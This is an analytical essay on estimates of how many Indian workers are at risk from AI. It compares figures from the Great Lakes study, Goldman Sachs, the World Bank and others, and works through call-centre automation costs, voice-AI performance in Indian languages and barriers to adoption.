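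The same method gives about 148 million exposed workers, or 25% to 26% of the total, under either assumption about the urban share.

That number is large for a country with so few office jobs. In ICPP's data, managers, professionals, technicians and clerks outside farming make up only about 14% of workers. Even if all of them were counted as exposed, almost as many again would have to come from other occupations to reach that number. Most of these would probably be shop and service staff, who make up about another 13% of workers. "Above average" therefore seems to be a fairly low threshold here, as it was for the shop workers in the invented table. The white paper compares its index with an alternative, but Makhana Mornings notes that the comparison doesn't recalculate the urban and rural shares, so it is unclear how far the 148 million depends on the choice of index.

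### Reconciling 197 million, 46 million and 11.4%

The figures "197 million" and "11.4% of the workforce" in the same report can't describe the same people. If they did, the workforce would be about 1.73 billion, which is more than the whole population of India. The percentage doesn't fit the 46 million either, because that would require a total of about 404 million workers, which matches none of the usual bases.

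The table below converts the figures using several possible bases. The 620 million figure is an approximate upper value for broader definitions of work, which include people who work only as a sideline.

| Base | Size (millions) | 11.4% of the base (millions) | 197 million as a share | 46 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-farm workers aged 15–59 (ICPP) | 300 | 34 | 66% | 15% |
| All workers aged 15–59 (implied by ICPP) | 490 | 56 | 40% | 9% |
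| All workers aged 15 and over, weekly measure | 560 | 64 | 35% | 8% |
| All workers, broader measure | 620 | 71 | 32% | 7% |

The study's base includes rural workers and unpaid family helpers, and nothing in its description limits it to non-farm work. The last two rows are therefore the best guide, and they put the substitution figure at probably 64 to 71 million workers. If the 11.4% is a share of non-farm workers only, the figure would be about half that.

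It seems the 197 million cannot be the number of workers exposed to AI, because that group is only about 148 million. India would need nearly 800 million workers for 197 million to be a quarter of the total.

The 197 million figure fits better as a count of all workers whose jobs score high for routine tasks, whether or not AI can do those tasks. Pudhari News describes it this way in its summary, though not in its headline. The size is also roughly right. In ICPP's data, clerks, craft workers, machine operators and labourers outside farming make up about 35% of all workers, and 197 million is 33% to 35% of the study's implied base. The match may be a coincidence, since other combinations of occupations would reach the same total. But the group can't include all farm workers, because they alone make up about 39% of ICPP's workforce, which would exceed the study's total.

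The 11.4% is harder to explain. Researchers commonly sort jobs by both exposure and complementarity. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* does this, and gives call-centre agents and secretaries as examples of high exposure with low complementarity. If the Great Lakes researchers had used only those two scores, every exposed worker outside the 46 million would count as at risk of substitution. That would be about 102 million people, or 17% to 18% of workers, well above 11.4%.

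Roughly 35 million exposed workers therefore seem to belong to neither group. The most natural explanation is that the researchers counted workers as at risk of substitution only if their jobs were both exposed to AI and routine-heavy. That would also explain why the researchers had to drop street vendors when a task measure was missing. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and they may have used a different rule, such as a higher exposure cut-off for substitution.

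### Routine-heavy jobs that AI does not threaten

If that inference is right, about 65 million of the 197 million workers have jobs that are both routine-heavy and exposed to AI. The other 130 million or so have routine-heavy jobs with below-average exposure. A headline that puts all 197 million at risk from AI would then overstate the study's own estimate by a factor of three.

Even if all 148 million exposed workers had routine-heavy jobs, 49 million of the 197 million people in routine-heavy jobs would not have above-average exposure. So at least about a quarter of the workers in the headline figure have jobs that the study itself doesn't class as exposed to AI. If the 46 million who could benefit are in non-routine work, as seems likely for teachers and doctors, the number rises from 49 million to at least 95 million.

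Many of them probably work in factories or on building sites. The World Bank gives factory work, farming and firefighting as examples of the low-exposure jobs that make up most employment in South Asia.

The 197 million also excludes workers in exposed jobs that aren't routine, and these could include much of the software industry. The World Bank groups application programmers with call-centre agents as people in "routine, remote jobs", but a score for routine tasks might well separate the two. If it did, programmers would be among the roughly 35 million exposed workers in neither of the study's groups, although they are among the people most often mentioned in the Indian debate about AI.

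Calling even the 65 million "at risk" goes further than the scores justify. As CSEP also points out, high exposure doesn't show whether AI will replace anyone. Pudhari News nonetheless tags its article with the search phrase "AI job loss India 2026".

### What a head count hides

Adding up survey weights counts each worker once, however many hours they work. The PLFS's weekly measure classes people as employed if they worked for at least one hour on any day of the week. A woman who stitches blouses for three hours a week adds as much to the total as a factory tailor who works sixty. If part-time workers are more common in routine-heavy jobs than in others, the study's 35% of workers account for less than 35% of the hours Indians work, and probably for an even smaller share of what they earn.

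Each unpaid helper also counts as one worker. Among self-employed people outside farming, ICPP classes 76% as own-account workers, who run a business without hired labour, and 7.3% as employers. The remaining 17% or so must be unpaid household helpers. The same subtraction gives a share of about 40% in farming. A family shop with an owner and two unpaid relatives adds three workers to a count of jobs at risk, although it provides only one income.

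Second jobs cause a different problem, because these counts usually give each person a single occupation. If a farmer spends the dry months keeping accounts for a grain trader, the survey's main occupation code would be farming, which has low exposure, and the total would leave out the bookkeeping that software could take over. A clerk who also owns a field would count as fully exposed, despite having the field to fall back on.

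The largest loss of information is within each job. An occupation just above the cut-off adds all its workers to the total, and one just below adds none, even if AI could do nearly the same share of the tasks in both. According to Hindustan Times' *AI may automate specific tasks, not entire jobs* (2026), Ravindran and Srividhya raise a similar objection to judging whole professions in their white paper, and add that doing so can obscure which groups of workers AI affects.

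Another method is to count work instead of workers. Suppose each exposure score in the invented table is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do. Multiplying each score by the number of workers in the occupation and adding the results gives the equivalent of 24 million full-time jobs, compared with 33 million people above the cut-off. Almost a third of that work, equal to 8 million jobs, is done by farmers, labourers and tailors, who are classed as unexposed in the head count. This method only works for scores that measure a share of tasks, so it can't be used with the AIOE.

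Goldman Sachs estimates that generative AI could automate 9% to 17% of tasks in India's non-farm workforce, according to IANS, and that 8% to 12% of jobs face a meaningful substitution risk. These ranges are not interchangeable, because some of the automatable tasks are in the 42% to 48% of jobs that Goldman expects AI to complement, where workers would hand over part of their work and keep the job.

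## Comparing the figures with other estimates for India

Estimates of the share of Indian jobs at risk from AI or automation range from 2.9% to 69%. Part of this variation arises because the percentages refer to different groups of workers. Most of the rest depends on which technology researchers considered and how they separated jobs AI could take over from jobs it could help with.

### Goldman Sachs

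In July 2026 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *Gen-AI in India: Jobs Crosswinds, Productivity Tailwinds*. Its economists expect generative AI to complement more workers than it replaces, according to Business Today's *AI could boost India's productivity more than it cuts jobs* (2026). Rediff's *How Generative AI Will Reshape India's Job Market* (2026) reports that they consider 8–12% of non-farm jobs at risk of substitution, think AI could complement 42–48%, and expect no effect on the remaining 40–50%.

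Goldman also gives a range, estimating that AI could do 9–17% of non-farm tasks. The bank's economist Santanu Sengupta told IANS that the figure depends on how complex a task AI can handle. The width of the range therefore reflects uncertainty about the technology and has little to do with the quality of Indian employment data.

The "complemented" category includes many jobs in which AI would do only a small part of the work. In a 2023 global report, Goldman's economists treated an occupation as likely to be substituted if AI could do at least half of it. Suppose AI could do half of the tasks in the Indian jobs at risk and none in the unaffected jobs. In the lower estimate, the jobs at risk would then account for 4 of the 9 percentage points of automatable tasks. The other 5 points would be spread over the complemented jobs, which make up 42% of all jobs, so AI could do an average of about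 12% of the tasks in each. The same calculation for the higher estimate gives about 23%.

These percentages measure what AI could do, and Goldman expects the economic effect to be smaller and gradual. IANS reports that the bank expects AI to add about 0.4 percentage points a year to India's labour productivity growth over the next decade, or 0.8 points if AI advances faster than expected. Over ten years that adds up to roughly 4% or 8%, about half the corresponding share of tasks. Productivity gains and shares of tasks are only loosely comparable, but the difference suggests that Goldman doesn't expect firms to automate everything they could by the mid-2030s.

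In 2023 Goldman estimated that AI could automate 11–12% of full-time-equivalent employment in India, against a global average of about 18%, according to Business Standard's *Only around 11% of Indian jobs can be automated with AI*. Full-time equivalents measure an amount of work, but the headline describes the figure as a share of jobs, which makes it easy to mistake for support for the Great Lakes study's similar 11.4%.

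Goldman's approach has the advantage of leaving out farming. Language models can do little farm work, so including farmers mostly lowers the percentages without adding information about the workers who might be affected. But leaving farmers out makes the results easy to misread, because a reader who mistakes 12% of non-farm jobs for 12% of all jobs will overstate the number of workers at risk by well over half.

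### Two estimates that use ILO scores

*GenAI and the Future of Work in India* (Mehta, Awasthi and Mehta, 2025, *IASSI-Quarterly*) applies the ILO's exposure scores to workers in the 2023–24 PLFS. Of all workers, including farmers, it classes 76.9% as manual, 20.2% as augmentable (another word for complemented) and 2.9% as having high automation potential. In a workforce of 560 million, 2.9% is about 16 million people.

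Finance, business services and communication had the most replaceable jobs, while public administration, health and education had the most augmentable ones. Farming and construction had the most manual jobs, which are largely insulated from generative AI, though other machines, such as harvesters or sewing robots, might still be able to do the work. Mehta and colleagues conclude that India will probably shift gradually towards augmentable work instead of facing a sudden disruption.

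This estimate is probably the easiest to reproduce because it combines a public survey with public scores. It also covers the whole workforce and uses a cautious definition of automation. For estimating how many Indians have jobs that a chatbot-like system could take over almost entirely, 2.9% is a better starting point than any figure for "exposed" workers.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, has similar figures for developing countries as a group. It estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and complement 16.2%. In high-income countries, the shares are 14.2% and 18.7%. Rich countries therefore have about three times the share of jobs that AI could automate, but only a slightly larger share that it could complement.

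The exposure data come largely from Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), *Disruption without Dividend*, which the World Bank lists among the report's background papers. They applied the 2025 ILO index to India and 134 other countries, which together have about 67% of the world's workers. They treated jobs in the top two of the index's four gradients as at risk of automation and jobs in the bottom two as having potential for augmentation.

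Many national surveys, like India's, don't record occupations in enough detail for the index. For those countries, Gmyrek and colleagues used average scores from a "donor" country with better data, matched on mix of occupations, internet use, income, population and region. This is a reasonable way to fill the gap, but it makes any single country's result less certain than the average for a large group of countries. The World Bank's estimate is most useful for comparing countries, because it uses the same scores everywhere.

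It isn't obvious why Mehta and colleagues' figure for automation is lower than the World Bank's, since both rely on ILO scores. Mehta and colleagues may have set a stricter threshold for "high automation potential". Farming also employs a larger share of workers in India than in developing countries as a whole, which would lower the Indian figure.

### How 4.5% of jobs in developing countries became 4% of jobs in India

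In October 2026 several news outlets reported, as a World Bank finding, that about 4% of Indian jobs are at risk. The figure came from a remark by Neelkanth Mishra, an executive director of the World Bank Group, at the Indian launch of the report. Times of Oman's *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption* (2026) quotes him telling the news agency ANI that "slightly above 4 per cent" of jobs in India are at risk of disruption, compared with a share in the mid-teens in most developed markets. Executive directors represent member countries on the Bank's board and don't write its reports.

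Mishra may have had a separate figure for India, since India is in the background paper's sample. But Mishra's two numbers are so close to the report's 4.5% and 14.2% that they may instead be rough versions of the averages for the two groups of countries. Either way, the figure is plausible. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that less than 3% of jobs in low-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with about 6% of men's jobs and 10% of women's jobs in upper-middle-income countries. India is a lower-middle-income country, so its share is probably somewhere in between.

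The wording became stronger as people repeated the figure. The report describes 4.5% of jobs as "amenable to automation". The World Bank's press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), describes the same jobs as "at risk". Mishra applied the idea to India. The day after that interview, a headline in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) credited the World Bank with the claim that AI has already affected 4% of Indian jobs, although the original figure measured what AI could do.

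### Where the 69% figure came from

A much higher estimate, that "up to 69 percent" of Indian jobs are at potential risk of automation, still circulates. Gupta and Singh (2026) cite it in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation*, the eGrow Foundation paper that also supplies some of the labour statistics above, and credit it to the World Bank and the consulting firm McKinsey.

In a speech in October 2016, Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, cited research based on the Bank's data that put the share of jobs threatened by automation at 69% in India, 77% in China and 85% in Ethiopia. The Bank had published such estimates in its World Development Report that year, using Frey and Osborne's scores for American occupations. The 69% figure predates the release of ChatGPT in 2022, so it cannot be an estimate of the effects of generative AI.

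Frey and Osborne considered a much broader technology: computer-controlled equipment, including robots. With other researchers, they judged whether it could do each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend the judgements to about 700. Many farm, factory and building jobs got high scores. The method had no separate category for workers whom machines would help and did not consider whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker. The World Bank pointed out in 2016 that low wages and slow adoption would reduce the effect in poorer countries, but people who repeat the 69% figure rarely mention this.

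India's mix of jobs confirms that the 69% figure must include a lot of physical work. Only about 54–61% of Indian workers have jobs outside farming, so even if machines could do all of those jobs, the figure would also have to include at least tens of millions of farm workers to reach 69%.

Ethiopia, the poorest of the three countries, has the highest share of jobs at risk in the 2016 figures, whereas poor countries have the lowest shares in the World Bank's 2026 figures. The order reverses because the earlier figures cover machines in general, which can replace the manual and routine work more common in poor countries, while the later ones cover generative AI, which affects the office jobs more common in rich countries.

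Gupta and Singh's table of sectors doesn't support 69% either. It gives automation risks of 65–75% for services, 35–50% for agriculture and 55–70% for manufacturing, which average 49–62% when weighted by the number of workers. The three sectors have about 498 million workers in the table, close to the paper's figure for the whole labour force. The paper also includes an IMF estimate that AI will affect about 40% of jobs in its list of Indian employment indicators, but that estimate is a global average.

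A broad measure still has some value because AI may spread to manual tasks, which the World Bank's 2026 report lists among the factors that will determine AI's effects in developing countries. If cheap and capable robots arrive, the low estimates for generative AI will leave out most of the workers affected. But the 69% figure is an old guess at what machines might eventually do, so it should not be presented as comparable to estimates for today's AI.

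### The estimates side by side

The table includes both Great Lakes figures, 197 million and 11.4%, because they probably measure different risks. Their definitions are inferred from the study's arithmetic.

| Estimate | Technology | Base | What counts as at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Lakes, routine-heavy jobs (2026) | Probably automation in general | All workers aged 15–64 | A high score for routine tasks | 197 million, about 35% |
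| Great Lakes, substitution risk (2026) | AI | Probably all workers aged 15–64 | Probably a job that is both exposed to AI and routine-heavy | 11.4%; another 46 million (about 8%) could benefit |
| Goldman Sachs (2026), reported by Rediff | Generative AI | Non-farm workers | Substitution by AI | 8–12%; another 42–48% complemented |
| Goldman Sachs (2023), reported by Business Standard | AI, including generative AI | Full-time-equivalent employment | Work that AI could automate | 11–12% |
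| Mehta and colleagues (2025) | Generative AI | All workers | High automation potential on ILO scores | 2.9%; another 20.2% augmentable |
| World Bank (2026) | Generative AI | All workers in low- and middle-income countries | High exposure on the ILO index | 4.5%; another 16.2% complemented |
| Mishra's remark (2026), reported by Times of Oman | AI | Jobs in India | "Disruption", not defined further | Slightly above 4% |
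| Kim's speech (2016) | Computers and robots | Jobs in India | Jobs that machines could technically do | 69% |

### Putting the estimates on a common base

Multiplying Goldman's figures by the share of workers outside farming converts them into shares of all workers. That share was 54% in the 2023–24 PLFS and about 61% in ICPP's 2025 data, which cover a narrower age group. This assumes that AI puts no farm jobs at risk, which is close to what Goldman and the ILO expect of generative AI.

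Goldman's 8–12% then becomes between 4.3% (8% × 0.54) and 7.3% (12% × 0.61) of all workers, and its 42–48% becomes 23–29%.

If the study's 11.4% is a share of all workers and includes no farm jobs, it can be converted to a share of non-farm workers. The result is about 19% if non-farm workers make up 61% of the workforce (11.4% ÷ 0.61), or 21% if they make up 54% (11.4% ÷ 0.54).

| Estimate | At risk of substitution | Could benefit | All exposed workers |
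|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues | 2.9% | 20.2% | 23% |
| World Bank, developing countries | 4.5% | 16.2% | 21% |
| Goldman Sachs, converted | 4–7% | 23–29% | 27–37% |
| Great Lakes | 11.4% | about 8% | 25–26% |

Most of the difference between Goldman's 8–12% and the World Bank's 4.5% is due to their different bases. In a workforce of 560 million, Goldman's estimate comes to 24–41 million workers, and the World Bank's average would come to about 25 million, which is within Goldman's range.

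After conversion to a share of all workers, the study's figure is between 1.6 and 2.7 times Goldman's, although the original figures of 11.4% and 8–12% appear to agree. It is also about two and a half times the World Bank's figure and four times that of Mehta and colleagues.

The estimates differ less on how many workers are exposed at all than on what will happen to them. The study's 25–26% is close to the 21% and 23% from the ILO scores, and just below Goldman's range. Mehta and colleagues estimate that seven workers could benefit for each one at risk, while the World Bank estimates between three and four. Goldman's ratio is probably four or five to one. In the Great Lakes study, more workers are at risk than could benefit.

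If the 11.4% were a share of non-farm workers, it would be 6–7% of the whole workforce, and the study's estimate for substitution would agree with Goldman's. But their estimates of how many workers could benefit would still differ. Goldman's 42–48% of about 300 million non-farm workers is 126–144 million people, around three times the study's 46 million.

### Why the estimates still differ

The choice of exposure index probably makes little difference here, as with the rankings of Indian occupation groups. When the World Bank compared six sets of scores, the correlations were 0.72 to 0.91, except for those with a measure of exposure to image recognition. A fourfold difference in the number of workers at risk must therefore come largely from the rules researchers apply to the scores.

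These rules can classify the same shop assistant differently. Suppose AI could do 30% of the job, such as checking stock and answering questions about prices. Under the half-the-work rule in Goldman's 2023 report, the assistant is complemented because AI can do less than half the job. Gmyrek and colleagues also give shop assistants as an example of workers whom generative AI could help. A method like the IMF's gives more weight to the job's setting. It may rate the assistant's complementarity as low, because errors in a shop are rarely serious and the work needs little training. The Great Lakes study would then count the assistant as at risk of substitution if the job is also routine-heavy and has above-average exposure.

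Shop and service staff outside farming make up about 13% of Indian workers in ICPP's data. Moving about half of them from "could benefit" to "at risk" would raise the World Bank's "at risk" share from 4.5% to the study's 11.4%. It would also lower the World Bank's "could benefit" share from 16% to about 9%, close to the study's 8%. One decision about a few large occupations could therefore account for nearly the whole gap, though this doesn't prove that shop workers are the reason.

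The study's rule may count too many workers as at risk, because low complementarity shows that a job has little protection from AI, but not that AI can do most of it. The half-the-work rule can count too few. If AI takes over 30% of the tasks of ten shop assistants, the owner may be able to manage with seven, even though AI could not replace any one of them. The higher figure is more useful for identifying workers whom such staff cuts could affect, and the lower ones for identifying jobs that AI could do almost alone.

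The estimates of workers who could benefit are probably too high. In poorer countries, Gmyrek and colleagues' augmentation group includes many plant and machine operators, a large share of whom are drivers. A language model seems unlikely to make a truck driver much more productive. Gmyrek and colleagues also found that, in the countries with suitable data, 66.9 million of the 441.8 million workers in the group had no internet access.

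All the recent estimates may also overstate exposure in India, since they don't adjust for differences in tasks between countries. When Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted for these differences using skills surveys from 46 countries, several poorer countries, including Sri Lanka, Ghana and Laos, fell well down the ranking. ICPP calls for an Indian survey of tasks and skills comparable to O\*NET. This would probably lower most of the estimates, but it would not determine which exposed workers should be counted as at risk.

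Better AI would raise the estimates, since it may become able to do alone some jobs that it can now only assist with. But this could close only part of the gap with the 197 million. If every augmentable job in Mehta and colleagues' count became automatable, 23.1% of workers, or about 129 million people, would be at risk. At least 68 million of the workers in the headline figure would still have jobs that Mehta and colleagues class as manual. Those workers would be at risk only if machines could do physical work much better or much more cheaply.

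## What must happen before an exposed job is lost

A clerk or call-centre agent in an exposed occupation will lose the job to AI only if four further conditions are met. The AI must do the tasks well enough in the language and place where the worker does them. It must cost less than the worker. The employer must be able to install it and willing to rely on it. The saving must not bring in so much extra business that the employer still needs the worker.

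*AI Adoption*, a 2024 discussion document from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes the process as a funnel. All tasks that AI can do enter at the top. Some drop out because the return on investment is too low, others because errors would do too much harm or nobody can check the result, and a few because unions or established firms resist. Firms hand the remaining tasks to AI.

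### From a task to the labour market

Ravindran and Srividhya use call centres to illustrate the four levels in their white paper. Verifying a customer's one-time password is a task. A first-line agent's job combines that task with password resets and questions about orders. Customer service executives are an occupation, and hiring across the outsourcing industry is a labour-market outcome. Public debate often jumps from tasks to labour-market outcomes, as when people conclude that radiologists will no longer be needed because software can read CT scans. This overlooks the employer's decision about how to divide up the remaining work.

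An employer can decide to cut a job even if AI cannot do all of it. If an agent's remaining tasks would fill only two hours a day, the employer may give them to a specialist who handles the leftover work from several former jobs.

In the white paper's first group of jobs, a person mainly checks what AI has done. Low cost is the usual reason for automating these jobs, but some tasks, such as advanced legal research, need the most capable and expensive models. The group also includes sewer-cleaning robots, which are used to keep people out of danger, and firms that automated too much and then reversed course. In the second group, a person still does the core of the job because customers want human judgement, because the law or the consequences of an error require someone to take responsibility, or because AI is not yet good enough. These categories correspond to the first three conditions,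 but none deals with demand.

One industry can have jobs in both groups. In outsourcing, AI increasingly handles payment reminders and appointment confirmations, while people keep the calls that mix a billing dispute with a complaint. In software, coding assistants write much of the routine code, while senior engineers still design systems and trace complicated faults. Ravindran and Srividhya describe their classification as a hypothesis for others to test. Nearly all their examples come from formal firms.

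### Performance in Indian languages

Voice systems now handle Hindi about as well as English, at least in tests. Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Multilingual*, ran 4,500 simulated customer-service calls in six languages. Each voice system had to solve the caller's problem by looking up and changing records, and one of the Hindi callers spoke a fast mixture of Hindi and English. Task completion in Hindi was within 3.2 percentage points of English, and the difference was not statistically significant.

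But the systems failed many tasks in every language. The best system finished about 75% of tasks and the worst about 36%. Text systems did at least 17 percentage points better than voice systems in every language, although the two kinds also used different models. So customer-service workers who answer typed messages are probably easier to replace than those who answer the phone.

The Hindi also had mistakes that a native speaker would notice. The systems had female voices but used masculine forms for themselves in about half of the calls. (Their instructions did not specify a gender.) They sometimes left out *-ji*, the suffix that shows respect. A customer who only wants a refund might put up with these mistakes, but they matter more when a bank is trying to sell insurance to an elderly customer.

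Real telephone calls are harder to transcribe than simulated ones. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested 14 speech-recognition systems on 536 hours of unscripted telephone conversation in 15 Indian languages. They measured the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 words spoken. The best system had a rate of 5% in Hindi. The lowest rate from any system was about 18% in Bhojpuri and about 25% in Maithili. The researchers treat 20% as a rough limit for practical use. Average rates varied by district, from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat in Kerala.

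The speech recognition systems did worst with migrants, getting more than half of the words wrong for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu. Poor audio and very short utterances also raised error rates, which matters in customer service because callers often answer with a single word or a number.

Voice systems also have trouble with timing. *IndicFDB* (2026), a test of seven voice systems in ten languages spoken in India, found none that both replied quickly and coped with pauses. A system that replies quickly may interrupt a caller who pauses to find a policy number, but making it wait longer slows every exchange.

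All these tests predate the newest models, so they probably understate the quality of what a firm can buy today. The differences between languages will probably outlast the current error rates, because developers have much less recorded speech in Maithili than in Hindi. For now, two agents with the same occupation code and exposure score can face quite different risks, depending on whether their callers are in Delhi or in northern Bihar.

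### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company wants to replace a call-centre agent with a voice AI service. WageIndicator, a website that collects pay data, puts starting pay for an Indian contact-centre clerk at ₹20,976 to ₹39,605 a month after deductions, so ₹30,000 is a reasonable middle figure. That is a little above the minimum wage that central government rules set for clerks in the highest-wage areas, which Staff News (2026) gives as ₹1,008 a day, or about ₹26,200 for 26 days' work.

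If taxes, office space, equipment and supervision add half as much again, for a total of ₹45,000 a month, and the agent talks to customers for 5,000 minutes a month, the company pays ₹9 per minute of conversation. In their table of costs, Ravindran and Srividhya give ₹8–20 a minute for a human agent in India and ₹4–9 for a managed voice AI service. They write that a human agent costs four to five times as much as AI, but the figures in the table imply about twice as much. The calculation below uses ₹6.50 a minute for the AI.

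People will still have to do some of the work. If the AI completes 75% of calls, as the best system did in the test by Ray and colleagues, people must handle the other 25%. If checking the AI's calls takes another 5% of an agent's time, 30% of the human work remains.

For the American version, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports median pay of $44,770 a year for customer service representatives in May 2025. Adding the same 50% for overheads brings the monthly cost to about $5,600, or ₹520,000 at roughly ₹93 to the dollar, the rate implied by the conversion in Bloomberg Tax's *India Updates Central Sphere Minimum Wages April 1, 2026* (2026).

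| | Indian employer | US employer |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost of one agent | ₹45,000 | ₹520,000 |
| AI service, 5,000 minutes at ₹6.50 | ₹32,500 | ₹32,500 |
| Remaining human work (30%) | ₹13,500 | ₹156,000 |
| Total with AI | ₹46,000 | ₹188,500 |
| Change in cost | +2% | −64% |
| Highest AI price that breaks even | ₹6.30 a minute | ₹73 a minute |

The same AI service, with the same success rate, saves the American employer nearly two-thirds of the cost and the Indian employer nothing, yet both agents would have the same exposure score. To pay for itself, the AI must take over at least 72% of the work in India, but just over 6% in the United States.

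The Indian result depends on the assumed price of the AI, the cost of agents and the length of calls. If the AI cost ₹4 a minute, the employer would save about a quarter, and if it cost ₹9, the total bill would rise by 30%. An employer in an expensive city whose agents cost ₹20 a minute would save more than a third with the AI at ₹6.50. In the tests by Ray and colleagues, the system with the best completion rate averaged 24.7 minutes a call, against 12 to 14 for the others. If an AI took twice as long as a person over each call, its bill would double to ₹65,000, more than the agent costs.

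Indian firms report more favourable results for AI. In a survey by Nasscom, India's technology industry association, and the voice-software company Krisp, 61% of organisations said the cost of each eligible interaction had fallen by more than 20%, according to IANS's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Voice AI Gains Momentum In India* (2026) adds that 68% recovered their investment within 6 to 24 months. Savings of that size are possible in the calculation if the AI is cheap or the agents are expensive. But "eligible" suggests that the figure excludes calls the firms did not give to AI, so savings across the whole operation were probably smaller.

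Text chat looks much cheaper. Nikhil Gupta, co-founder of the chatbot company LimeChat, told Reuters in 2025 that a client paying ₹100,000 a month, about the cost of three customer-care workers, was automating the jobs of at least 15. That would be a saving of 80%. Gupta was describing his own company's product, but the client would still save money if the chatbot did the work of only five people.

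### Low wages and informal work

Most Indian workers earn less than the agent in the example. The National Statistics Office's *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026) gives average monthly earnings of ₹24,217 for men and ₹18,353 for women in regular salaried work. Self-employed men earned ₹17,914 and self-employed women ₹6,374. Reuters reports that Haptik, another Indian chatbot company, advertised the equivalent of a tireless employee for ₹10,000 a month at a webinar. That price is less than half of an average salary, but more than the average self-employed woman earns.

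Pay only partly explains why informal work is slow to automate. A self-employed tailor has no employer to compare their wage with the price of a machine. If the tailor buys an accounting app, the tailor gets the hour it saves. An unpaid nephew who minds a shop costs the owner no wage, so software that did his work would save no money unless he could earn some elsewhere.

Informal workers can still lose income without anyone automating their tasks. Ravindran and Srividhya describe several ways this could happen. Larger firms that use AI may undercut a small shop's prices, or laid-off office workers may stop buying tea and having their clothes ironed. Lenders that assess borrowers by their digital payments may refuse people who deal in cash. Ravindran and Srividhya do not try to measure these effects, and a count based on occupation scores cannot include them.

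*Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, a paper from the economic think tank ICRIER, reaches a similar view of sectors with many workers and low productivity. It finds that the risk of displacement there is limited for now, and presents the possibility that these workers will miss out on the gains from AI as the greater concern.

### Whether the employer can adopt it

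A firm may be unable to act on a favourable break-even calculation. In the Nasscom–Krisp survey, 31% of organisations were using voice AI in limited production and only 13% were using it widely. Banks, telecoms companies and online shops were ahead because they handle many similar calls.

Almost none of India's micro, small and medium-sized enterprises can afford systems built around the most advanced models. Ravindran and Srividhya cite a common estimate that India has about 63 million of these firms, which employ around 110 million people. The firms can instead use narrow tools, such as a camera that spots faulty parts or a sensor that warns of a worn bearing. Around Chennai, small makers of car components reportedly share such equipment because no single workshop could pay for it. A worker there may stop inspecting every part by eye and start responding to alerts on a screen. The evidence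 comes mostly from the companies that sell the tools, so it shows that such changes are possible but is a poor guide to how common they are.

The harm from mistakes can also outweigh the saving. Takshashila defines expected harm as the probability of an error multiplied by the damage it does. If an AI wrongly tells one caller in a hundred that a health policy covers an operation, and each mistake costs the insurer ₹5,000, the expected harm is ₹50 a call, almost as much as a human agent costs for a six-minute call (₹54). Takshashila rates health insurance enquiries as a good use of AI because the technology is mature and answers can be checked against the policy document, but whether that is right depends heavily on the error rate.

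The law reserves some tasks for people. An AI can draft a company's accounts, but only a chartered accountant can certify them. India's Motor Vehicles Act requires a driver to have effective control of the vehicle, which in practice rules out driverless trucks, however cheap they become. Dismissing workers is usually less of an obstacle. Infinity Compliance's *Unemployment rate falls to 3.1% in 2025; labour participation and wages improve* reports that 58.2% of salaried workers had no written contract, so many employers could dismiss them with little formality.

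Adoption can turn out differently from one company to another. Reuters reported that The Media Ant, an advertising agency in Bengaluru, replaced a six-person call centre with a voice agent called Neha, and 15 salespeople with bots that find and email potential customers. The agency's calls were probably well suited to automation, since Neha speaks English and mostly has to note what an advertiser wants. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive conceded that the drive to cut costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again for disputes and complex cases. But the AI continued to handle routine questions, so most of those 700 jobs probably did not come back.

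### Whether demand grows

If AI takes over 30% of the work of ten agents, all ten keep their jobs only if the number of calls grows by about 43%. If AI takes over 70%, the number of calls would have to more than triple.

Growth on that scale does happen in India, but it doesn't always create jobs. Partnership on AI's 2019 case study *Axis Bank* describes a bank that had 20 million customers and was adding more quickly. The bank introduced a chatbot partly to avoid the larger customer service team that its existing methods would have required. The personal-care brand Mamaearth gave Reuters a similar reason, saying it could not keep enlarging its support team forever. In such cases the company doesn't have to dismiss anyone, and the loss falls on people it would otherwise have hired, who are not included in a count of existing workers at risk.

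Cheaper software may create more work. According to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026), Nasscom expects small and medium-sized businesses to order custom software that they could not afford before. Nasscom estimates that the industry already earns $10-12 billion from AI services, according to Indian Infrastructure's *AI services generate $10-12 billion for Indian IT industry, says industry report*. That is about 4% of the $283 billion that Reuters gives as the sector's size. Nasscom also says revenue is growing independently of the number of employees, so even strong demand may not save all existing jobs. Demand for customer support has less room to grow, since people rarely call a helpline more often just because each call costs the company less.

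### Work for foreign clients

Low Indian wages give less protection to people who work for clients abroad. The foreign client compares AI with the supplier's price, which covers offices, managers and profit as well as the agent's wage. In Ravindran and Srividhya's table, offshore agents cost ₹8.5–23 a minute, with a midpoint of about ₹16. With AI at ₹6.50 and 30% of the calls still going to the supplier, the client would pay about ₹11.30 a minute. That would save the client 29%, while the Indian employer in the earlier example had nothing to gain from the same system.

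The client can also act more easily, because it can let a contract expire without dismissing any of its own staff. A whole team in India may then lose its work at once. Many contracts cover only the most standardised tasks, because those were the easiest to send abroad. An insurance clerk in a Mumbai office may be worth keeping to handle phone calls and missing papers, but a team in an outsourcing centre that only enters claims has no other tasks.

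Nasscom says that AI is narrowing India's labour-cost advantage and that some clients are already taking selected work in-house, Times of Oman reports. In July 2026 Moneycontrol's Hindi edition, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft, Uber and other large companies were using more AI in customer service, and that India and the Philippines were likely to be affected most. The investment bank Jefferies predicted in 2025 that AI would cost India's call centres half of their revenue within five years, and other back-office work about 35%.

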